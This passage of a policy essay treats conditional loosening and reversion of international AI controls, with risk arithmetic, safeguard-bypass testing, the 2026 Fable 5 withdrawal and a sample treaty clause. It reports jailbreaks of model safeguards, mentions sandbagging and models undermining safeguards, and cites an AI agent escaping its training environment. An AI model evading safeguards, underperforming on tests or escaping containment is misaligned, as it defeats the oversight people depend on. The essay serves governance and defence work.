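3. The developer adjusts these curves for measures it tested separately, such as banning accounts, and extends them into a single trend.
4. A model of would-be criminals turns that trend into a figure for risk. It estimates how many people would try, how many would give up at each level of difficulty, and how much harm the rest would do.

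Suppose 2,000 people a year would try to use an assistant to break into company networks, and testers need 40 hours to get the required help from it. If 5 per cent of those people would persist that long, 100 would succeed. If each caused $200,000 of extra damage, the expected harm would be $20 million a year, below an agreed ceiling of $50 million.

The developer can update this figure after release. If a new way round the safeguards cuts the time to 4 hours, and 40 per cent of people would persist that long, 800 succeed and the expected harm rises to $160 million, so the condition has failed. The calculation is useful for a downgrade because governments could act when the time falls, before anyone has reported an attack.

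The weak point is the model of would-be criminals. Testers can measure the 40 hours, but nobody can count the people who would try. If the true number is 6,000, the original safeguards already allow $60 million of harm and the condition was never met. A company that wanted to keep its relief would argue for 2,000, and a worried government for 6,000. The parties would do better to settle such numbers when they agree to the downgrade, then make the condition depend only on the hours. With 2,000 people and a ceiling of $50 million, for example, the safeguards would have to be hard enough to bypass that at least seven in eight people give up.

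The hours also depend on who does the testing. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get a system to give harmful answers to ten requests. Many succeeded with some of the requests, but none succeeded with all ten. The developers then opened the system to the public as a challenge, and within five days several people had got harmful answers to all ten. A government that had loosened a limit after the first result would have had to restore it within the week.

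A condition based on such tests should therefore specify the testers' skill, hours and pay, and include a public challenge before the downgrade begins. The requests should stay secret and change each year, since a company that knew them could train its model to refuse those and little else. A government institute with its own access to the model could run the tests. Developers should still be required to report new ways round their safeguards as they find them, because a yearly test would leave a failure undetected for six months on average. The estimate also assumes that the developer runs the model itself, because a developer cannot ban the account of someone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public).

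Safeguards against misuse do not cover models that act badly on their own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures more relevant to this problem, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents on its systems. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor such figures.

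Resident evaluators could notice a lapse much sooner than visiting ones. But they would be in a weaker position than nuclear inspectors if the company chose them and could ask them to leave. Under a treaty, governments could appoint the evaluators and treat any loss of access as a failed condition. That would avoid the problem that arose in Iran, where inspectors who were shut out could no longer say how much uranium the country had.

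### Defences that other people maintain

Whether a limit can be loosened may also depend on defences outside AI companies. If models that find software flaws are dangerous mainly because hospitals and power companies are slow to repair their systems, governments could loosen the limit on those models once repairs became fast enough. They could do the same for models that help design biological agents, once suppliers of made-to-order DNA reliably checked what they were selling and to whom.

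The table compares two such conditions with two that concern a developer's own work.

| Possible condition | Who could measure it | How fast it can worsen | Does the developer control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours that testers need to get past a model's safeguards | The developer or a government institute | In a day, if somebody shares a new method | Largely |
| Share of AI agents' actions under monitoring | The developer or resident evaluators | In a day, if the company changes its systems | Yes |
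| Time from a software fix to its installation | National cyber security agencies | Over months, though attackers can speed up in a day | Hardly |
| Share of DNA orders that suppliers screen | National regulators, through inspections and test orders | In weeks, if a supplier stops screening or a new one opens | No |

When a software company finds a flaw, it publishes a fix, called a patch, which protects only the users who install it. Publishing the patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. In March 2017, Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw later used in the WannaCry attack, but the attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers that May, including many in British hospitals. National agencies can scan the internet for machines that still run an old version, but they cannot see equipment inside a hospital's network unless the hospital reports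 it.

A condition on patching speed alone could mislead. Suppose users patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every ten days. If attackers need twenty days to turn a published patch into a working attack, a quarter of the machines are still unpatched when the attack is ready. If a new AI model cuts that time to two days, 87 per cent are unpatched, but an inspector who measured only patching speed would report that the condition still held. To get back to a quarter, users would have to patch half of the remaining machines every day.

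The condition should therefore compare how fast users patch a flaw with how fast it can be exploited. One version would require users to have patched at least three-quarters of the machines in a representative sample by the time testers, using the best available model, could exploit the flaw. This would be harder to measure than a number of days, and progress in AI could make the condition fail even if users had not been negligent.

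The natural measure for DNA is coverage, the share of orders that suppliers check against known dangerous sequences, but it can overstate protection because buyers with bad intentions can seek out suppliers that do not screen. Even if suppliers screen 95 per cent of orders, a buyer who knows which ones do not screen can avoid a check every time. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent may therefore give little extra protection while anybody can still find the remaining suppliers. Governments would learn more by checking whether any supplier still ships without screening. Regulators could place harmless test orders that should raise an alarm and count how many do. Laboratories that make their own DNA on small machines would need separate rules, since they place no orders that a supplier could screen.

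Even if suppliers screen every order, they could catch fewer dangerous ones than before. Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known threats, so it may miss sequences that AI tools have designed to work in the same way but look different.

Some researchers doubt that defences can justify loosening controls. Scher and colleagues think AI will probably produce at least one technology that is catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against. They also argue that even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they may in computer security, attackers may have capable models before all the critical systems are repaired. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are similarly pessimistic about defensive technology because biological weapons look easier to make than to stop. They want a halt to last until there is "justified confidence" that progress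 can resume without catastrophic risk.

The argument for keeping a limit even as defenses improve is much stronger for biology than for software. A company can fix a software flaw within hours of learning about it, but a vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute, even in an emergency. Governments could reasonably loosen a limit on AI finding software flaws when patching improves, while keeping a limit on AI designing pathogens no matter how many DNA orders suppliers screen. A single condition for all dangerous capabilities would be too strict for software or too lax for biology.

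Developers will object that they could lose relief because a hospital did not update its computers. The southern African ivory exporters were in the same position, since their sale depended on record-keeping in Japanese shops. The condition is not wrong for that reason, because the danger is the same whoever caused it. But threatening a developer with reversion cannot prevent failures outside its control, and a developer that could lose relief through no fault of its own has less reason to keep its promises.

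Drafters could deal with this by treating the two kinds of failure separately. If a developer's safeguards failed, that developer would lose its relief and perhaps pay a penalty. If the defences failed, the limit would return for every developer, with no finding of fault, until the defences recovered. Developers would then have a shared interest in paying for better defences, such as by finding and repairing flaws in widely used free software.

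### When a new model arrives

A safeguard test covers one model at one time. Later models may be better at evading the monitoring that contained earlier ones, and people may use them to attack the safeguards. OpenAI's framework lists "undermining safeguards" among the risks it is studying, along with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A test that was accurate for one model may therefore make its successor look safer than it is. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

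The elephant annotation in CITES treats every product it does not name as though it were still in Appendix I. An AI schedule could follow this precedent by naming the models that have passed the tests and keeping every other model under the strict limit until it passes too. The limit would then apply to a new model without anyone having to prove it dangerous. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, who knows most about the model and gains most from its release.

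The schedule would have to define what counts as a new model, and product names are a poor guide. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 22 points apart. Companies also update models in small steps. If the rule required a new test only after an update that raised the score by more than 5 points, a company could make five updates of 4 points each and gain 20 points without a new test. Measuring each update against the last version that passed would prevent this, because the second update would bring the total gain to 8 points and trigger a test.

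The tests also need updating. A list of harmful requests from 2025 may omit things that only a 2027 model can do, and a limit on testers' hours allows more testing when testers have better AI to help them. Someone would need the authority to make the tests harder without every party's consent, since companies and governments that benefit from the loosened controls could otherwise block each change. The parties could limit that authority by requiring some months' notice of changes, except when a test had plainly stopped working.

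More testing can overload evaluators. If each test takes six weeks and a company has a new version ready every month, evaluators will soon fall behind, and the company will press them to approve versions based on earlier results. Governments could run tests in parallel or accept fewer releases. The agreement should specify which, because evaluators will struggle to insist on more time when impatient companies are waiting.

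### Why quiet years prove little

Finke calls a lack of incidents weak evidence that it is safe to relax a limit, though governments may be tempted by the simpler condition that nothing has gone badly wrong.

Suppose governments think it equally likely that the world's defences are strong or weak. With strong defences the chance of a serious incident is 2 per cent a year, and with weak ones it is 20 per cent. Three years pass without an incident. The chance that the defences are weak falls from 50 per cent to

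0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.98³) = 35 per cent

That is some reassurance, but not much for a decision with catastrophic risks. Ten years without an incident would lower the figure to 12 per cent, but by then the models in use would be very different from those at the start.

The evidence is weaker still if the quiet years came while the limit was in force. Suppose the limit kept the chance of an incident at 1 per cent a year whether the defences were strong or weak. Three quiet years would then be equally likely either way, so the chance of weak defences would still be 50 per cent. Finke regards this as the most important objection, because safety under the restrictions does not show that development without them would be safe.

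Small incidents are common enough to count. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, according to Finke. But a rising total, like a rise in ivory seizures, is ambiguous, since it could mean worse safeguards, more users or better reporting. It can also be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its maker was responsible. Someone who wanted the limit to stay could also cause incidents on purpose.

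A serious incident is a better reason to restore controls than a lack of incidents is to loosen them. A safeguard can go many months without an incident and still be unsound, and a single serious failure can reveal that. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was being trained, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI decided for itself what to pause, but the parties to an agreement between governments would have to define a serious incident beforehand and say who could order a pause and what evidence would end it.

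## What can be taken back once an AI capability is released

How much a reversion can undo depends first on how the developer released the capability. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, a pause takes effect as soon as the developer switches it off. If people have already downloaded the model, their copies will still work even after governments fully restore the strict rule.

### Three forms of release

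The most limited form of release is hosted access for vetted users, in which a developer keeps the model on servers it controls and lets chosen organisations use it. In a public hosted release, anyone can open an account. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, so anyone can run a copy.

| Form of release | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo | Example from 2026 |
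|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted users | Close any account by name | What those users have already obtained | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Hosted access for the public | Close the service or tighten its safeguards | What users have already obtained, including users it cannot identify | Claude Fable 5 |
| Downloadable weights | Stop offering the file | Every copy that people have made | GLM-5.2 |

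In the third case, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute. Each copy includes the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but users can often remove them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked a few more times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive tasks that the safety group SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

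The permanence of open weights is also a reason to want them. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep patient data in the building, and no supplier or foreign government can switch the model off. A treaty that kept open weights under strict control would take that security away from honest users too.

Developers can begin with limited access, which is the easiest form of release to withdraw. Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to vetted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June 2026 it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger ones, went to the public. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Later that month, at the US government's request,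 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers.

Even open-weight developers sometimes release a model before publishing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. A treaty could require such an interval for testing, because no one can withdraw the model after the weights are published.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

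Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

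The closure was much broader than the government had ordered, because the developer did not know enough about its users to narrow it. It was also incomplete. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and some of the roughly 200 organisations with the older Mythos Preview kept it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had access. The European Union's cyber security agency had reportedly lost its access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

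The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could also write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

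The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that DW describes as operating and defending critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public could use the model again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, so users were still affected after the controls ended. It remained unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

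This was a reversion without a conditional downgrade, because nobody had stated beforehand what Fable 5's safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company received only verbal evidence. It complied, but argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law.

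Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The four criteria are how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The draft scale runs from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*. The Amazon finding would probably score low on the first criterion. Treaty parties could use such a scale, though preferably with someone other than the developer doing the scoring.

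### What remains after access closes

Closing a hosted model stops new requests but does not recover the answers that users have saved. If a criminal used the model to find a flaw in a payroll program, they can still exploit it after the model is closed, until companies install a fix. Repairs also last, so a month of access for defenders can leave software permanently safer.

Usage records can help a developer limit the damage from a breach. Anthropic kept customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. With records kept that long, a developer that discovers a breach after 14 days has data on all of it and can warn the makers of the affected software, but if discovery takes 45 days, the records from the first 15 days are gone.

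Knowledge of how to build a model also survives a withdrawal. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the laboratory that made Kimi K3 scaled up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments. Withdrawing an American model would leave all of those in place. A government could restrict publication of new methods, but researchers would still know the existing ones.

Another developer may also have trained its own model on the withdrawn model's answers, which is called distillation. A company that collects 50,000 answers a day has about 2.5 million after 51 days, and it can keep training on them after its account is closed. If it publishes the new model's weights, part of the withdrawn capability becomes available again in a form that nobody can withdraw. Fable 5's safeguards cover distillation as well as hacking, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude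 Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Identity checks help by making it harder for a company to collect answers through thousands of false accounts.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Even completely closing access to a model loses much of its value once a downloadable model can do the same things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open-weight models take to catch up. For each one, he finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of overall capability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its level 93 days earlier.

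The gap was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. For a treaty, the gap at release is more useful because it measures the time between a closed model and its first downloadable equal. It varies by model, and was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

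Closed models have a longer lead in cyber security. In October, Lee and Barry compared models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). They found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap widened between July and October.

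The choice of test matters in other fields too. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on tests with private questions and by four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers may have prepared for the questions they could see. A treaty body that relied on public tests could therefore conclude too early that a downloadable model had caught up.

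Forecasts of the gap can quickly become outdated. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on one index of overall capability. Epoch AI's October figure, which covers only cyber capabilities, is at the bottom of Amodei's range.

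### Fifty-one days to close access

Suppose inspectors take 14 days to detect a breach, governments take 30 days to decide what to do, and developers take 7 days to close access. The breach then lasts 51 days. If it began on the day of release and an open-weight model with the same capability appears 90 days after release, more than half of the lead over open-weight models has gone before the strict control returns.

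| Time until an equal open-weight model appears | Share used up after 51 days | Days left after full closure | Days left after a partial restriction on day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 80% | 13 | 49 |
| 90 days (round figure for overall capability) | 57% | 39 | 75 |
| 195 days (six to seven months, for cyber security) | 26% | 144 | 180 |

The result is worse if the breach starts later. With a 90-day lag, a breach that begins on day 60 leads to closure on day 111, three weeks after anyone could download an equal model. Reversion is most useful in a model's first weeks, which is also when inspectors know least about it.

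Developers can close access faster than the example assumes. Anthropic did so within hours, although a treaty would have to allow for several companies, the cloud services that resell their models, and customers who need time to switch. Cutting the last step from seven days to one would still leave a total of 45 days. The 30-day decision is the longest step, and governments are unlikely to judge a disputed breach well in much less time. They can shorten the dangerous period more by restricting the riskiest uses as soon as inspectors report a failure and making the full decision later. If the restriction takes one day to apply, it begins on day 15.

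### A sample clause

The clause below applies this to one capability, finding software vulnerabilities. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

1. This clause covers any AI model that finds at least 30 of the 100 unpublished flaws in the monitoring body's test programs.
2. Verified users may use a covered model on its developer's servers under the weaker schedule. A verified user is a person or organisation whose identity, country and purpose the developer has checked. Every other form of release stays in the stricter schedule, which allows use only by the developer and by national cyber security agencies.
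3. The weaker schedule applies while two conditions hold. (a) Testers with verified accounts need at least 100 hours to make the model write a working attack that no downloadable model can write. (b) For at least 16 of 20 widely used programs, users have installed a security fix on three-quarters of sampled machines before testers can turn that fix into a working attack.
4. When the monitoring body reports that a condition has failed, developers must, within 24 hours, stop opening accounts and block requests for working attacks. Existing users may still find and repair flaws in their own software. A failure of (a) affects the developer concerned, and a failure of (b) affects every developer.
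5. The parties vote within 30 days of the report on whether to continue the relief. If two-thirds of those voting agree, the relief continues and the restriction ends. Otherwise, access returns to the stricter schedule on day 30, and developers close it within seven days. If a repeat test before then shows that the condition holds, the monitoring body withdraws its report and the restriction ends.
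6. After a reversion, the weaker schedule applies again once both conditions have held in two tests in a row.
7. The parties pay for the monitoring body two years in advance. Its staff, its mandate and its access to developers' servers continue under both schedules, and no vote on relief can change them.

Paragraph 2 uses the same strict default as the elephant annotation, so a form of release that nobody foresaw would start under strict control. It also addresses the difficulty of June 2026, because a developer that has already checked its users' countries and purposes can restrict some users without shutting out all of them.

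Neither condition depends on how many flaws people discover. Disclosures of serious flaws rose steeply in October 2026, which alarmed many people. But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks much of the activity was people hurrying to patch the internet. If the rule used raw counts, defenders' success could trigger a reversion that works against them.

The condition on fixes would be hard to meet from the first day. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM 5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published as code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even careful users could not have installed those fixes in time. If many of the 20 programs had the same problem, the downgrade could not begin until their makers stopped publishing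 fixes before the updates were ready.

Paragraph 5 ends relief by default but leaves out the reverse veto. With that veto, one large power could use any alarm to close a rival country's most profitable AI service. Under the two-thirds rule it would need allies, though not many, since 14 governments can end the relief if 40 vote.

The last paragraph is included because the panel of experts on Iran existed formally but was not operating when the sanctions returned. A government is most likely to withhold money just after a finding it dislikes, and advance payment covers that period.

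### A false alarm

If a researcher reported the same bypass that Amazon found, the clause would require the monitoring body to first ask whether a downloadable model could write the same attack. If Anthropic's account is right, Kimi K2.7 could write it, and the body would have no reason to report a failure.

If a report were filed in haste and repeating the test took ten days, developers would stop opening new accounts and block some requests during that time. Existing users could keep repairing their own software. In June, by contrast, every user of Fable 5 lost the model for more than two weeks.

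The restriction would still hurt honest users. Security teams often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, and software makers may ignore a report without one. An automatic filter will also block some ordinary repairs. Three such alarms in a year would mean 30 days of disruption, enough to make some companies choose an open-weight model that nobody can restrict.

The clause handles mistakes well only when they are corrected quickly, so a disputed test is the bigger danger. If the monitoring body has not finished its repeat test by day 30, an innocent developer must win two-thirds of the votes, some of them cast by governments whose companies compete with it. The developer could recover its access by passing two further tests, but by then it might have lost three months of sales.

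### A major power that rejects the reversion

Suppose the condition on safeguards really has failed, and the parties vote 25 to 15 to continue the relief. That is two votes short, so access must return to the stricter schedule. The developer's government, a major power, calls the test biased and tells the company to keep its service open.

The clause does somewhat better here than Resolution 2231 did. The monitoring body has its staff and money, and no member can stop it from publishing its findings. But the government can keep inspectors away from servers on its territory, and they can then report only that they no longer know what the company is doing.

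Washington could stop Fable 5 within hours because it was ordering an American company under American law, which no foreign government could have done. Other parties could block the service on their own networks and forbid their companies to pay for it, but a determined attacker could connect from a country that did neither. The problem would be worse if the failed condition was the one on fixes, because every other developer would have to close its service while one competitor stayed open. Those developers' governments would soon come under pressure to ignore the vote as well.

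Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition enforce its limits with sanctions, visa bans and export controls on AI chips, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. These measures could work against a small country, but they depend on the United States and China acting together, and a refusal by either would remove half of the enforcement. No wording in the clause can remove this dependence, so governments could only make refusal less likely, for instance by agreeing on the testers and the test programs before any company has a service to lose.

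### An equal model from outside the treaty

In the third case, every party complies, but a company in a country outside the treaty then publishes the weights of a model that finds flaws as well as the models covered by the treaty do.

The first condition adjusts sensibly because it counts only attacks that no downloadable model can write. From that day far fewer attacks count, and developers are not punished for revealing what anyone can already obtain. The second condition, however, harms defenders. Attackers use the new model to turn fixes into attacks faster than users can install them, and the monitoring body reports a failure. Developers must then restrict hosted access for verified users, most of whom are defenders, while attackers keep their own copies of the model. Thirty days later, the clause may end the defenders' access altogether.

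An exception could prevent this. The monitoring body would repeat the failed test using only downloadable models. If those models produced the attacks just as quickly, closing hosted access could not restore the condition, and the relief would continue unless two-thirds of the parties voted to end it. Whether hosted access caused the failure is easier to establish than what caused a rise in elephant poaching, because testers can repeat the test without the hosted model.

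The drawback of the exception is that each strong model an outsider publishes makes more of the remaining controls useless, so the least careful developer in the world gradually sets the standard for everyone. Developers inside the treaty would also ask why they may not publish the weights of equally strong models. They would have a fair point about this capability, though a model that matches another at finding flaws may be more dangerous in other ways.

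Closed models lead open-weight models by six or seven months in cyber security. Defenders with early access can use those months to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equal tool, and AISI describes the gap as this kind of preparation time. While that lead lasts, Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models has already made the debate about restricting access irrelevant. But the lead is temporary, so a clause that treats it as permanent will fail.

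How long the lead lasts depends heavily on which countries join the treaty. The open-weight models closest to the frontier, such as Kimi and GLM, are Chinese, so a treaty without China would have to work within their present lag behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, whereas a pause by both countries would probably hold for a couple of years before another developer did. A 51-day reversion would use up only 7 per cent of a two-year lead.
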